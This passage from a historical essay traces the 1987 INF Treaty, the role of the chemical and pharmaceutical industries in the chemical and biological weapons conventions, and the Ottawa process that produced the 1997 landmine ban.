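Early in 1987 several people told Gorbachev to negotiate the intermediate-range missiles separately. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, said so at an international forum in Moscow. Velikhov had organised the forum with Jerome Wiesner, another veteran of the 1967 talks. Sakharov also argued for the change privately with two American scientists.

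A group from the Council on Foreign Relations, a private American organisation, visited Moscow from 2 to 6 February. The group included former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance and former defence secretary Harold Brown. They met Gorbachev, Akhromeyev and Gorbachev's close ally Alexander Yakovlev. According to the National Security Archive (2019), they told Akhromeyev that the package was blocking progress, but he defended it.

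On 25 February Yakovlev sent Gorbachev a long memorandum about the visit. He recommended separating the issues, mostly because of politics in Washington. He argued that the American right was strong, the scandal had weakened Reagan, and little time remained to sign anything before Reagan left office. He added that a major Soviet initiative would limit the damage to European opinion of the Soviet Union when Soviet nuclear tests resumed the next day.

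The Politburo agreed to untie the package on 26 February. Gromyko, who had answered Baruch at the UN four decades earlier, made the formal proposal. Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, followed Yakovlev's reasoning closely. Even Sokolov spoke in favour, though he later criticised the treaty. Gorbachev announced the decision two days later.

No earlier case has such a short, well-documented path from a private meeting to a government decision. The records identify the visitors, the official who wrote up their views, and the leaders who repeated his arguments the next day. The National Security Archive takes the memorandum as evidence of the visit's impact. But Gorbachev had probably made up his mind before the Politburo met, and Yakovlev may have used the visitors to support something he already wanted. The US government had also been officially requesting a separate treaty.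 The visit probably helped Yakovlev make his case at the right moment, a greater effect than can be shown for most of the meetings in earlier decades.

The scientists contributed less directly, by making SDI seem less frightening. A Soviet government commission under Velikhov had concluded that prototypes of laser and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. This conclusion had little effect at first. In July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office, his government approved two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons, mainly because the defence industry wanted them. Podvig's documents suggest that leaders with doubts had no practical alternative to offer.

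After Reykjavik, the Politburo ordered faster work on cheaper ways to defeat an American missile shield. Engineers studied missiles that would burn their fuel faster, leaving less time to hit them, and missiles that would rotate so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. Podvig argues that these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to reduce their arsenal. The explanation is plausible, but the Defence Council received the finished plans only in July 1987, five months after the Politburo had decided to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately from limits on the shield. Earlier studies and Velikhov's advice could have reassured Gorbachev before that decision.

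Savranskaya and Blanton also credit Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, another physicist, with reducing the fear of SDI, but they think the trust Gorbachev had gained from two summits may have mattered more. They are sceptical of one writer's claim that Sakharov's speech broke the deadlock, because Gorbachev's internal papers point to other people. Velikhov regretted the package, which he said had wasted half a year and perhaps the chance of a treaty on long-range missiles while Reagan was in office.

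### The treaty and the excluded marshal

Negotiations moved quickly once the package was dropped. In April 1987 George Shultz, the American secretary of state, asked Gorbachev to include the Oka, a new Soviet missile, in the treaty. Soviet engineers had tested it only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500, and the Soviet military strongly opposed including it. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze agreed before Akhromeyev joined the meeting, and nobody told him. Press reports the next day made it look as though he had been there throughout.

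Sokolov called the concession on the Oka a "state crime". In May, Mathias Rust, a West German amateur pilot, flew a small plane across Soviet territory and landed near Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov. Officers who kept complaining faced threats of party discipline. The military's grievance was weaker than it appeared, because papers prepared for a meeting of senior officials in October acknowledged that a modified Oka could fly up to 600 kilometres. The drafters advised against telling the Americans.

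Kennedy won over the Joint Chiefs in 1963 by promising them more underground tests and modern laboratories. Gorbachev could instead overrule his generals, since no independent legislature would ask for their opinion, but doing so damaged relations between the army and Shevardnadze.

Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington in December 1987. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. Soviet negotiators accepted very intrusive inspections, and in some respects offered more than the Americans wanted. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the two countries used inspections for these missiles before using them for long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher. The treaty therefore gave later negotiators a working precedent.

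### Opening secret sites

Velikhov did not always get his way. The Pentagon had claimed that lasers at Sary Shagan, a Soviet test range, could attack satellites. On 7 February 1987 Velikhov suggested that Gorbachev invite Americans to visit the site. The Central Committee refused five days later, after its staff warned that visitors would notice how old the equipment was. By hiding this weakness, the officials were helping the Pentagon to exaggerate the threat.

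He had more success with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which Washington called a violation of the ABM Treaty. The treaty required early-warning radars to stand near the border and face outwards. In an internal note from December 1986, Katayev (1986) admitted that this one faced inland and broke the rule. In September 1987 Gorbachev let Velikhov take members of Congress, Cochran and some journalists there. The visitors took more than 1,000 photographs. Velikhov said they concluded that the radar could not guide interceptors, which made the breach less dangerous than it had sounded.

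The American government learned little from the visit, because the CIA had correctly identified the radar's purpose in a secret report the year before, but Congress and the public learned a good deal more. Gorbachev offered to suspend construction for a year, but Shultz insisted that the Soviets dismantle the radar. In a November 1987 paper, five senior Soviet officials still hoped to trade it for an American concession. Shevardnadze admitted the violation only in 1989, and said the leadership had needed time to learn the truth. Hoffman doubts this, since Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 paper.

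In July 1989 American scientists measured radiation from a nuclear-armed cruise missile aboard the Soviet cruiser Slava, in the Black Sea, to see whether detectors could reveal a warhead. The Soviets had rehearsed for weeks, fearing that the Americans would learn too much about the warhead's design. According to Velikhov, the US Navy completely opposed the experiment. A few days later Velikhov took the visitors to Sary Shagan, the site he had failed to open in 1987. Von Hippel found lasers no stronger than those Western factories could buy, and called the place "sort of a relic".

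These visits weakened some inflated claims about Soviet weapons, but they came too late to explain the INF Treaty. Gorbachev had already separated INF from the rest of the arms control package when the congressmen went to Krasnoyarsk, and the 1989 trips took place more than a year after the signing.

### Evangelista and his critics

Scholars have used these episodes to argue that contacts across borders can change even a secretive state's policy. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) finds that a transnational community of disarmament supporters had considerable success on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista argues that the foreigners mattered because they gave a closed society information and ideas that sometimes helped its moderates against hardliners.

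Evangelista's argument depends on how the Soviet state worked. Few outsiders could reach anyone important, but if the leader accepted an idea, he could usually impose it. Evangelista's paradox is that when Soviet politics opened up after 1989, activists could promote their policies more freely but had less success getting governments to adopt them. Velikhov's career fits this fairly well. He joined the new Soviet parliament hoping to reform the army and achieved little, although he blamed Gorbachev's turn to the right more than the new institutions.

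A receptive leader also makes the scientists' influence harder to measure, because he can choose advisers who tell him what he already believes. Velikhov's advice on SDI was much the same from 1983 to 1987. The government gave it little weight in 1985 and acted in line with it in 1987, after two summits and a change in political priorities. His advice may have been necessary for the later decision, but it was not enough on its own.

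Gorbachev's acknowledgement of Pugwash, which Kraft and colleagues cite, doesn't settle the matter either. In 1997, Velikhov did not name Pugwash among his three main channels. People such as Doty also moved between several groups, so a leader who thanked one group might have been thanking much the same scientists who worked in the others.

The main rival explanation is economic. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that scholars have produced dozens of elaborate models of how ideas influenced Soviet policy, but only a few simple accounts of economic constraints. Military spending did worry Soviet leaders. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in January 1986 that the country could not revive unless it escaped the arms race. Economic decline is therefore a better explanation than any conversation between physicists for why Gorbachev wanted a deal. It explains his specific decisions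 less well. He approved costly weapons research in 1985 despite the same economic problems, and those problems do not easily explain why he let an environmental group into Kazakhstan or agreed to scrap the new Oka missile, which was expensive to destroy.

Reagan's own wish to abolish nuclear weapons also mattered. His government had proposed the treaty's central bargain in 1981, so Soviet scientists did not have to invent it or persuade him to accept it. A president who shared his officials' suspicions might have rejected the January 1986 plan outright. Podvig finds that SDI mostly made negotiations harder, which is consistent with the deadlock at Reykjavik, though some of Reagan's admirers argue that it forced Moscow to give in.

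Von Hippel gives more credit to the public. He thinks that a mass movement to freeze the arms race, which filled the streets of New York in June 1982, helped push Reagan towards disarmament, and that Gorbachev saw Western protesters as allies. The Politburo record gives this some support, since Shevardnadze argued in February 1987 that the Soviet Union needed to regain the European public's trust. But the largest protests had come years earlier, so they cannot explain why the Politburo acted that month.

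Without the scientists, the two governments would probably still have signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, because Reagan had proposed one and Gorbachev wanted an agreement. They might have signed it later, perhaps after Reagan left office. The seismic stations are stronger evidence of the scientists' influence. Neither government was planning to let Americans monitor Semipalatinsk in 1986, and it is hard to see who else would have arranged it.

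### What became of the treaties

The treaty on long-range missiles that Gorbachev had wanted from Reagan came in 1991. This first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) cut both countries' arsenals. Von Hippel estimated that by late 2025 the world's stock of warheads had fallen by 85 percent, but Russia and the United States had stopped reducing theirs and China was adding to its own.

Inspections under the INF Treaty stopped in 2001, long after the missiles had been destroyed. The United States announced in October 2018 that it would withdraw, and accused Russia of developing a banned missile. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. New START, a later agreement on long-range weapons, was in force from 2011 until it expired in February 2026.

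## Industry inside and outside the room: chemical and biological weapons

Most arms treaties before the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which governments signed in January 1993, limited the weapons that armies held and left private factories alone. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, treats the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a rare exception because it stationed foreign inspectors outside missile plants. Limiting what armies held was not enough to ban chemical weapons, because ordinary companies make and sell many of the ingredients, so the CWC sends international inspectors into commercial plants. American chemical companies helped to shape these inspections and then lobbied for the treaty. In the 1990s, American drug companies objected to proposals for similar inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention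 (BWC), and talks on those inspections collapsed in 2001.

### Why chemical companies feared inspectors

Thiodiglycol is used in inks and dyes, but a single reaction turns it into mustard gas. An inspector tracing a factory's thiodiglycol must look at the factory's stocks, equipment and sales records. A competitor could use the same information to work out how the factory makes its products and who buys them. By 1989 protecting industrial secrets had become a central issue in the Geneva talks on a chemical weapons ban, and the big producers disagreed about inspections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*.

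The companies also had reasons to cooperate. Governments had linked private sales to the spread of chemical weapons, and had tied European firms to Libya's attempts to develop them. The industry's reputation had suffered from Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, and no company wanted to look like a defender of poison gas. If a treaty was coming anyway, companies that joined the talks could influence the rules.

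Trial inspections gave chemical companies a way to take part in the talks. A team would try out the proposed procedures at a working plant, so that diplomats and the company could see which records inspectors needed and which secrets inspectors might learn. The CBW Events catalogue lists a paper on one such trial that Australia submitted to the Geneva conference in June 1986. Will Carpenter, an executive at the chemical company Monsanto, was a principal representative of the American industry in the trials and the negotiations, according to the Washington research institute CSIS (2004).

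Carpenter also worked with Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who campaigned against chemical and biological weapons. Carpenter (1990) agreed in a letter to join the advisory committee of a bulletin on the convention. Carpenter (1992) sent Meselson comments on how the treaty should treat riot control agents such as tear gas, and asked whether clearer wording was worth a delay. The two men fit Haas's idea of an epistemic community better than the American and Soviet seismologists of 1959 did, although Carpenter still had his employer's interests to protect.

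### The Canberra conference

In September 1989, Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, chaired a conference of governments and chemical companies in Canberra. Accounts put the number of governments between 65 and 70. Industry representatives, who by one newspaper's count spoke for 95 percent of the world's chemical production, issued a seven-point statement supporting a ban on chemical weapons and the destruction of all stockpiles. An Australian delegate said the global industry had never before made a joint statement on anything. Iran and Iraq, which had recently fought a war involving chemical weapons, took part in the conference, but Libya and Syria stayed away.

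The conference was large and public, and most of the bargaining had taken place beforehand. American, European, Japanese and Australian companies had negotiated privately for months. The last holdouts were developing countries, which feared that a ban would slow their economic growth.

The Canberra conference deserves only part of the credit for the treaty. Bernauer's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the talks, also cites a conference in Paris that January as a sign of rapid movement. In a statement in PM Transcripts, the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, noted that the American and Soviet foreign ministers had agreed in the same week as Canberra to exchange data and test verification methods. The two largest owners of chemical weapons were therefore already moving towards a treaty, though the talks took another three years.

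The conference probably mattered most because it publicly committed the companies to a position they had reached in private. They would have been embarrassed to return to Geneva and oppose inspections in principle. Evans followed up by putting together a small team in Geneva whose scientific adviser, Robert Mathews, drafted the lists of chemicals and the verification rules, according to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*. In March 1992 Australia presented a complete draft, which helped restart stalled negotiations.

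### The rules that resulted

The convention bans any toxic chemical made or kept for use as a weapon. For inspections, it sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules.

| | Typical chemical | Commercial use | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost none | Members can make only small amounts, for purposes such as medicine and protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Limited | Plants above a set output declare their activities and accept inspections |
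| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Very large | As above, with higher thresholds and lighter inspections |

The schedules let inspectors concentrate on a small part of a huge industry. In Australia, officials surveyed more than 3,000 companies and organisations and found about 150 with relevant facilities or activities, according to Chemistry in Australia's *Closing Pandora's box*. Mathews also helped extend the system to more of the industry, so the companies did not get the narrowest possible treaty.

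A member that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of any site on the other's territory. The accused government cannot refuse, but it can use "managed access". Its officials may cover equipment, put away papers, switch off computer screens and let inspectors enter only some of the rooms, which the inspectors choose. The officials must make a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions another way. They can also limit chemical tests to checking for listed substances. An inspector could then learn that a reactor contained no trace of a nerve agent without learning the recipe for the pesticide inside it. Other rules bind the inspectors to secrecy. Managed access was useful to governments too, since they had military sites to protect.

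### The fight in the Senate

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented 175 American companies, led the industry's campaign for ratification. *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) gives the fullest account of the campaign. The treaty had been largely the work of the Reagan and Bush administrations, and the military supported it, so most people expected an easy vote. But President Bill Clinton did little to promote it before Republicans won control of the Senate in 1994.

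Opponents claimed that the treaty would ruin the companies that were asking for it. In July 1996, aides to two leading Republicans, Jesse Helms and Trent Lott, invited industry representatives to a meeting and lectured them for an hour on the damage the treaty would do to their businesses. By late August, Republican staff had begun refusing to meet industry lobbyists at all, which was unusual so close to an election. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate OK of Chemical Weapons Pact Not Assured* reported that about 25 senators were against the treaty by September and others were leaning that way. The administration asked Lott to withdraw it from consideration.

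Hungary then became the sixty-fifth country to ratify, which meant the convention would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. Members would have to restrict trade in listed chemicals with non-members, so American exporters stood to lose business if the Senate delayed.

The industry's lobbyists were most useful when opponents made claims about business. When Helms handed out piles of forms that he said companies would have to complete, industry representatives showed senators the much shorter forms they had helped the government design and test. Critics cited the National Federation of Independent Business as an opponent until the group said this was "one hundred percent incorrect". Some critics then attacked the companies' motives. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the association might support the convention because it could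 increase sales of dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran.

On 24 April the Senate consented by 74 votes to 26. Smithson gives most of the credit to two Republican senators, Richard Lugar and John McCain, and adds that undecided Republicans paid particular attention to the chemical industry and to retired military commanders. She and Parachini had worked for ratification, so they had reason to overstate the campaign's influence, but they also describe large concessions by Clinton, many of which had nothing to do with chemicals. He agreed to 28 conditions on ratification and promised to submit changes to two other arms treaties to the Senate. At the same time, he approved his administration's plan to merge three agencies into the State Department, which went further than a Helms bill he had vetoed a year earlier.

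The failure in 1996 shows that industry support was not enough to win ratification. But the treaty would probably have failed if industry had opposed it, because its critics would have had companies backing their warnings and needed only eight senators to switch sides.

### Nixon's decision and a treaty without inspectors

The United States gave up biological weapons much earlier, in November 1969, when President Nixon announced that it would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. Meselson had pressed for this for years, and he knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard. He argued that germ weapons added little to the security of a country with nuclear weapons, and that by developing them the United States would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a similar scale.

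Meselson had unusually direct access, but the government had already begun its own review of these weapons. Commanders also had little use for a weapon that might take days to work and could infect their own side. Meselson probably strengthened the case for giving up biological weapons completely, but it is harder to argue that Nixon would have kept a large arsenal without him.

The BWC followed in 1972, without inspections or an agency to carry them out. Mathews writes in *Reflections of a negotiator on the BTWC Ad Hoc Group* that several governments regretted the lack of verification as soon as the negotiations ended in September 1971. They had good reason, because the Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly kept developing biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme.

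Members started with small fixes to the convention. In 1986 they began exchanging information each year on biodefence programmes and high-security laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association. An expert group called VEREX later studied whether verification was feasible and identified measures that would strengthen the convention. Formal talks on a legally binding protocol began in 1995.

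### The drug industry's objections

*Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests* sets out the position of the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main association of American drug companies. PhRMA feared that its members would lose trade secrets, suffer unjustified damage to their reputations and have to pay for new regulation. It wanted any monitoring to rest on due process and a presumption of innocence, because companies developed medicines with many of the same technologies that a state could use to make weapons.

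The fear for reputation was reasonable, because a visit from weapons inspectors could worry a drug company's customers and shareholders even if the inspectors found nothing. Companies objected especially to "clarification visits", in which inspectors would resolve questions about a facility's declaration. Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld that companies saw such a visit as a "low-hurdle challenge inspection", with the same bad publicity and the same risk that a knowledgeable visitor would learn something valuable.

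In February 1994 Russian officials had toured a Pfizer plant in Indiana under a separate arrangement among Russia, Britain and the United States. The State Department handled the visit badly, and the drug industry became warier of foreign inspectors. Chemical companies had learned about inspection through trials they helped to plan, but this visit gave drug companies a bad first impression of it.

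The American side also wanted a "green light" rule for the most serious inspections, under which an inspection would proceed only if three quarters of a governing council voted for it. Under the CWC, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. On a council of 40, an accused government would need 30 votes to stop an inspection under the CWC's rule, but only 11 members voting no or abstaining under the green-light rule.

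The two sides had some common ground. In 2000 PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists published a joint paper on the protocol, now on the website of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It describes a draft that required declarations only from the "most relevant facilities" and did not ask for proprietary information. Governments could take the steps they thought necessary to protect secrets during a visit, provided they tried to answer the inspectors' questions another way. This was much like the managed access that chemical companies had accepted.

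### Washington rejects the protocol

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations in Geneva that the United States could not support the draft protocol. He said it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk", according to International Information Programs' *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). The talks collapsed that summer, Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

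Mahley also criticised some governments for hoping to abolish the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate controls on exports that could help a chemical or biological weapons programme. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, complained that on this issue he had attacked other delegations' demands instead of identifying flaws in the draft. The complaint is partly fair, though a government can reasonably worry about how its partners intend to use an agreement.

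Mahley said years later that Washington had been concerned that many people saw the CWC as a model for the protocol (Dando and Whitby, 2025). The concern had a technical basis. Armies need tonnes of nerve agent, so an inspector can compare the ingredients a factory bought with the products it sold. But bacteria multiply, so a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity from one small vial, using equipment that also makes vaccines, and sterilise the equipment afterwards. The BWC also permits work on deadly agents for protective and other peaceful purposes, so inspectors who found anthrax in a vaccine laboratory would still have to decide what its staff intended to do with it. Inspectors of national atomic plants would have had to make a similar judgement in 1946.

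Declarations and visits could make a large secret programme harder to hide and force a government to keep its lies consistent, so the draft's supporters did not need to claim that inspections would catch every violation. Julian Perry Robinson, a British specialist quoted in the joint paper, thought the chemical system "affords useful parallels" because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Both arguments are sound, but the parallel does not extend to sampling. A test for a listed chemical can give a yes or no and reveal little else, whereas a live culture from a drug company's fermenter may itself be the trade secret, since anyone who has it can grow more.

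### How much did industry explain?

PhRMA is an unusually good comparison because it took part in both disputes. According to the Congressional Record, it joined the chemical associations in 1997 in urging the Senate to approve the CWC. At the same time, it was resisting visits under the biological protocol. Drug companies therefore did not oppose all weapons inspections. They seem to have thought that biological inspections threatened more of their secrets and, after the Pfizer visit, that the government might not protect them.

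The drug companies almost certainly influenced the draft, since they had pressed for stronger protection during visits, but they are a less convincing explanation for its rejection. Wasil and colleagues, who study these treaties for lessons about AI, attribute the American decision to concerns about proprietary information. That leaves out Mahley's other reasons, national security and doubts about verification. The Defense Department and the CIA also had secret biodefence research that inspectors might have exposed, which was harder to give as a reason in public than business secrets.

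The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, while Congress ordered the destruction of the chemical arsenal only in 1985, so the difference can't be that Washington valued biological weapons more. The CWC would oblige other countries to destroy weapons that the United States was already giving up. The protocol would have added inspections to a ban already in force, and American officials doubted that these would expose cheats and expected them to put the US biodefence programme at risk. A new administration had also inherited the protocol talks from Clinton, whereas the CWC had come from Republican presidents.

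The United States would probably have rejected the protocol in 2001 even if the drug companies had supported it. Earlier trial inspections might at least have produced a better draft and removed one of the government's objections. A group of industry experts, including Carpenter, drafted plans for trial biological inspections in 2004, three years after the protocol talks ended.

### What the chemical companies got in return

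The chemical companies got a say in the inspection rules and reporting forms, protection for their secrets, and continued trade with other member countries. The Senate added further safeguards. If an American company does not consent, inspectors need a warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection. They also may not take samples out of the United States for analysis.

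The treaty's own protections for confidential information do not seem to have hindered inspections much. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade reported in *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Australia* that inspectors had been able to do their work while officials protected confidential information. The department was not an independent judge of its own government's compliance, and Australia had nothing to hide, but its report is some evidence that inspection and confidentiality are compatible.

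The ban on exporting samples is more damaging. Krepon feared that China, Russia and Iran would copy it, leaving inspectors with only the tests they could run on site. It is unclear who was most responsible for the ban. Krepon blames an unnecessary concession by the president's own staff, while Smithson says that Senate aides insisted on it. Neither says that the chemical companies demanded it. Meselson's allies and the companies had already accepted the treaty's own rules for protecting samples, and the manufacturers' association supported ratification "unconditionally" in 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism*. The worst concession therefore seems to have been made to win votes in Washington, since the companies already supported the treaty without it.

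The United States was also slow to apply the treaty to its own companies. The Acronym Institute called the US failure to declare its industrial activity one of the most glaring gaps in the convention's early years. Other members had less reason to open their factories while the United States, which had done most to design the inspections, held back.

The treaty has still achieved far more than the BWC. In July 2023 its inspection agency announced that members had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons, according to ASNO's *Celebrating 32 Years of Australia's Commitment to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*. The announcement did not cover undeclared weapons, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining and did not fully cooperate with inspectors. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, so managed access was never tested in the hard case negotiators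 designed it for.

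## The landmine ban: a treaty made without the major powers

The United States helped negotiate every treaty described so far, and in 2001 its objections were enough to end the talks on biological inspections. By contrast, Canada and a group of mostly small and middle-sized countries organised the negotiations for the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. More than 120 governments signed it, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined. The case therefore tests whether a weapons treaty is possible without the agreement of the major powers' leaders.

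An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close, and it can do so decades after it was laid. The White House's *Banning Anti-Personnel Landmines* (1997) estimated that 100 million mines were in the ground, threatening people in 64 countries every day. More than 100 governments probably held another 100 to 200 million, according to *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (2009).

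### Weak limits in Geneva

An international convention had restricted the use of mines since 1980. Its members met to strengthen it, finishing in Geneva on 3 May 1996. More than 40 states already wanted a total ban, but the conference worked by consensus, so a single government could block one. China, Russia and India took an active part in the talks. The members agreed on tighter rules about which mines armies could use and how.

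Even the definition was weak, because it covered only mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, explain that the International Committee of the Red Cross feared a government would claim some other primary purpose for what was plainly an antipersonnel mine. Both men worked for the Red Cross and were hardly neutral, but they add that many people thought the agreement was the strictest then possible. Two weeks later President Clinton promised to seek a worldwide ban "as soon as possible".

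### Canada's deadline

Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to a conference in Ottawa that October. Fifty took part fully and 24 came as observers. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended the conference by asking everyone to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet written. His proposal surprised the other governments, but the Red Cross, the UN secretary-general and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines supported it immediately.

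The meetings that followed became known as the Ottawa process. Austria circulated a draft within weeks and hosted 111 governments in Vienna in February 1997 to discuss it. Germany held a meeting on verification in April. In June, 156 states attended a conference in Brussels, and 97 of them signed a declaration supporting a comprehensive ban. The signatories included 13 of NATO's 16 members, according to the Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*.

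Only states that supported the declaration, and so endorsed the aim of a ban, could vote at the final conference in Oslo; the rest could only observe. In Geneva, by contrast, the least willing government had been able to hold everyone back.

### The campaign, the Red Cross and the core group

Human Rights Watch and other organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. According to Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Convention and the Nobel Prize* (1998), charities working in heavily mined countries had brought the problem to international attention. The campaign could criticise governments by name. The Red Cross had to be more careful, but it employed military officers who could speak to armed forces that would not have listened to campaigners.

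A core group of governments from several regions, including those of Colombia and the Philippines, met informally to plan each stage of the Ottawa process. These meetings were private, but the participants already agreed on the aim and mostly discussed how to bring in other countries. Human Rights Watch (2011) recalled that some of the process's meetings developed the text, while many others were meant "to build political will" and ended with specific tasks for named people.

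Campaigners also took part on behalf of governments. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) found that at least four national delegations in Oslo, those of Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands, included someone from a non-governmental organisation. Some of them negotiated as full diplomats, which was extremely unusual in arms control.

In *Reversing the Gun Sights*, Price (1998) argues that campaigners taught governments what their interests were, even on security, where states usually decide for themselves. Human Rights Watch goes further and calls civil society the driving force. That probably gives governments too little credit, since Canada set the deadline, Austria wrote the drafts and Norway proposed the voting rules. The treaty rested on substantial elite agreement among foreign ministries, lawyers and campaign leaders outside the major powers.

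### Oslo

The Oslo conference opened on 1 September 1997 with 90 full participants and 32 observer states. The death of Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines, had just brought the subject enormous press attention. The rules allowed a two-thirds majority to settle any question on which consensus failed. The chairman, Jakob Selebi of South Africa, never called a vote. He could announce what most delegations wanted, because everyone knew the minority would lose a vote.

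African countries, some of them among the most heavily mined in the world, opposed any exceptions. Velin describes them as a bloc large enough to stop concessions to the United States. She lists 26 of them, so if all 90 participants had voted, they would have needed five allies to prevent a two-thirds majority, and they would have found those easily.

The United States had announced only in August that it would take part fully. It made several requests:

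- It wanted to keep a weapon that scattered antipersonnel mines together with anti-tank mines, and proposed to reclassify the smaller mines as devices protecting the larger ones. One negotiator compared this to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".
- It wanted an exception for Korea, and later asked to keep mines there for nine years.
- It wanted a right to leave the treaty if another country attacked it.
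- It wanted to exempt foreign-owned mines stored on a member's territory, which would have covered American stocks in allied countries.

The conference refused all the American demands. On 16 September the American delegation asked for another day to find support, and the Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton to discuss dropping every demand except a long delay. The campaign denounced the idea. The next day the Americans said they had found no support, and the delegates in Oslo approved the draft (RFE/RL, 1997).

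Clinton said that 37,000 American troops in South Korea faced a North Korean army of one million, and that mines were a key part of their defence. He said the Joint Chiefs of Staff had already modified their position three times. According to an RFE/RL press review, even the offer to sign with a nine-year delay had strained relations between the White House and the armed services. World BEYOND War's *ICBL (1999) Report by Human Rights Watch* notes that campaigners had published an open letter to Clinton from 15 retired military figures. However, he needed the support of serving officers.

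Delegates had good reason to refuse. They expected Russia and China to reject any clear ban, so a weaker text would have won over the United States at most, and every exception would have invited others. It is less clear that they were right to refuse the delay. Clinton announced the same day that he wanted alternatives to mines in Korea by 2006, nine years later. An American signature might have been worth the delay, although Clinton would still have needed 67 Senate votes for ratification.

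### Ten weeks that changed some minds

When the Oslo conference ended, estimates of how many countries would sign the treaty ranged from 70 to more than 100. In Ottawa that December, 121 or 122 countries signed, depending on the account. Velin had thought that Japan and Spain might not sign and that Greece probably wouldn't, but the Acronym Institute lists all three as signatories.

Japan had also wanted a delay. On 19 September the foreign minister, Keizo Obuchi, said it made no sense for Japan to pay for clearing mines in Cambodia and then reject the ban. He also said he respected the American judgement but wanted to study the question further. His statement suggests that the finished treaty forced some governments to make a choice they could have avoided if negotiations had continued indefinitely.

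Many countries would still have given up landmines without the Ottawa process. Austria had already banned its own, and support for a ban was growing before Axworthy spoke. But the main alternative was the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which also worked by consensus, and diplomats expected it to produce a ban on transfers at best. Canada's deadline and the change in voting rules therefore probably brought a comprehensive treaty forward by years.

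### Weak checks, large results

Negotiators disagreed about verification until the end. Germany wanted something like real inspections, while Mexico wanted none. A diplomat who was not in Oslo pointed out that mines can be made without a large factory and are easy to smuggle and hide. The negotiators agreed that each member would report on itself every year, and that a majority of members could send a fact-finding mission for up to 14 days. The Red Cross had urged governments not to let verification hold up the ban. The campaign later began publishing its own yearly report, the Landmine Monitor.

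The treaty took effect in 1999. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the latest Monitor, gives these results:

| | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Members | 162 |
| Members that have finished destroying stockpiles | 94, with more than 55 million mines destroyed |
| Members that report having no stockpile | 157 |
| Members that have cleared all known mined land | 32 |
| Non-members that produce mines or keep the option | 15, of which five seem to be active |

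Members supply some of these figures, and the organisation that publishes them campaigns for the treaty. But the Monitor does criticise members, and accuses Greece and Ukraine of illegally keeping stockpiles. Governments have destroyed far more weapons under this treaty than under most others, even though its inspections are much weaker.

Casualties are harder to interpret. The Monitor's records start in 1999, so they include no comparable figure from before the ban. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020 and 10 percent more than in 2024. Just over half of these casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty. In Myanmar, both the army and its opponents use mines widely, and in Syria, people were returning to land contaminated by earlier fighting (Los Angeles Times, *Global land mine casualties hit a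 5-year high*, 2026). The treaty could not have prevented many of these casualties without Myanmar's consent.

### Did the ban restrain countries that stayed out?

Supporters of the treaty often argue that it made mines shameful even for governments that never signed. Maslen and Herby expected this in 1998, noting that two major powers voted against the 1899 ban on dum-dum bullets, yet most states came to observe it.

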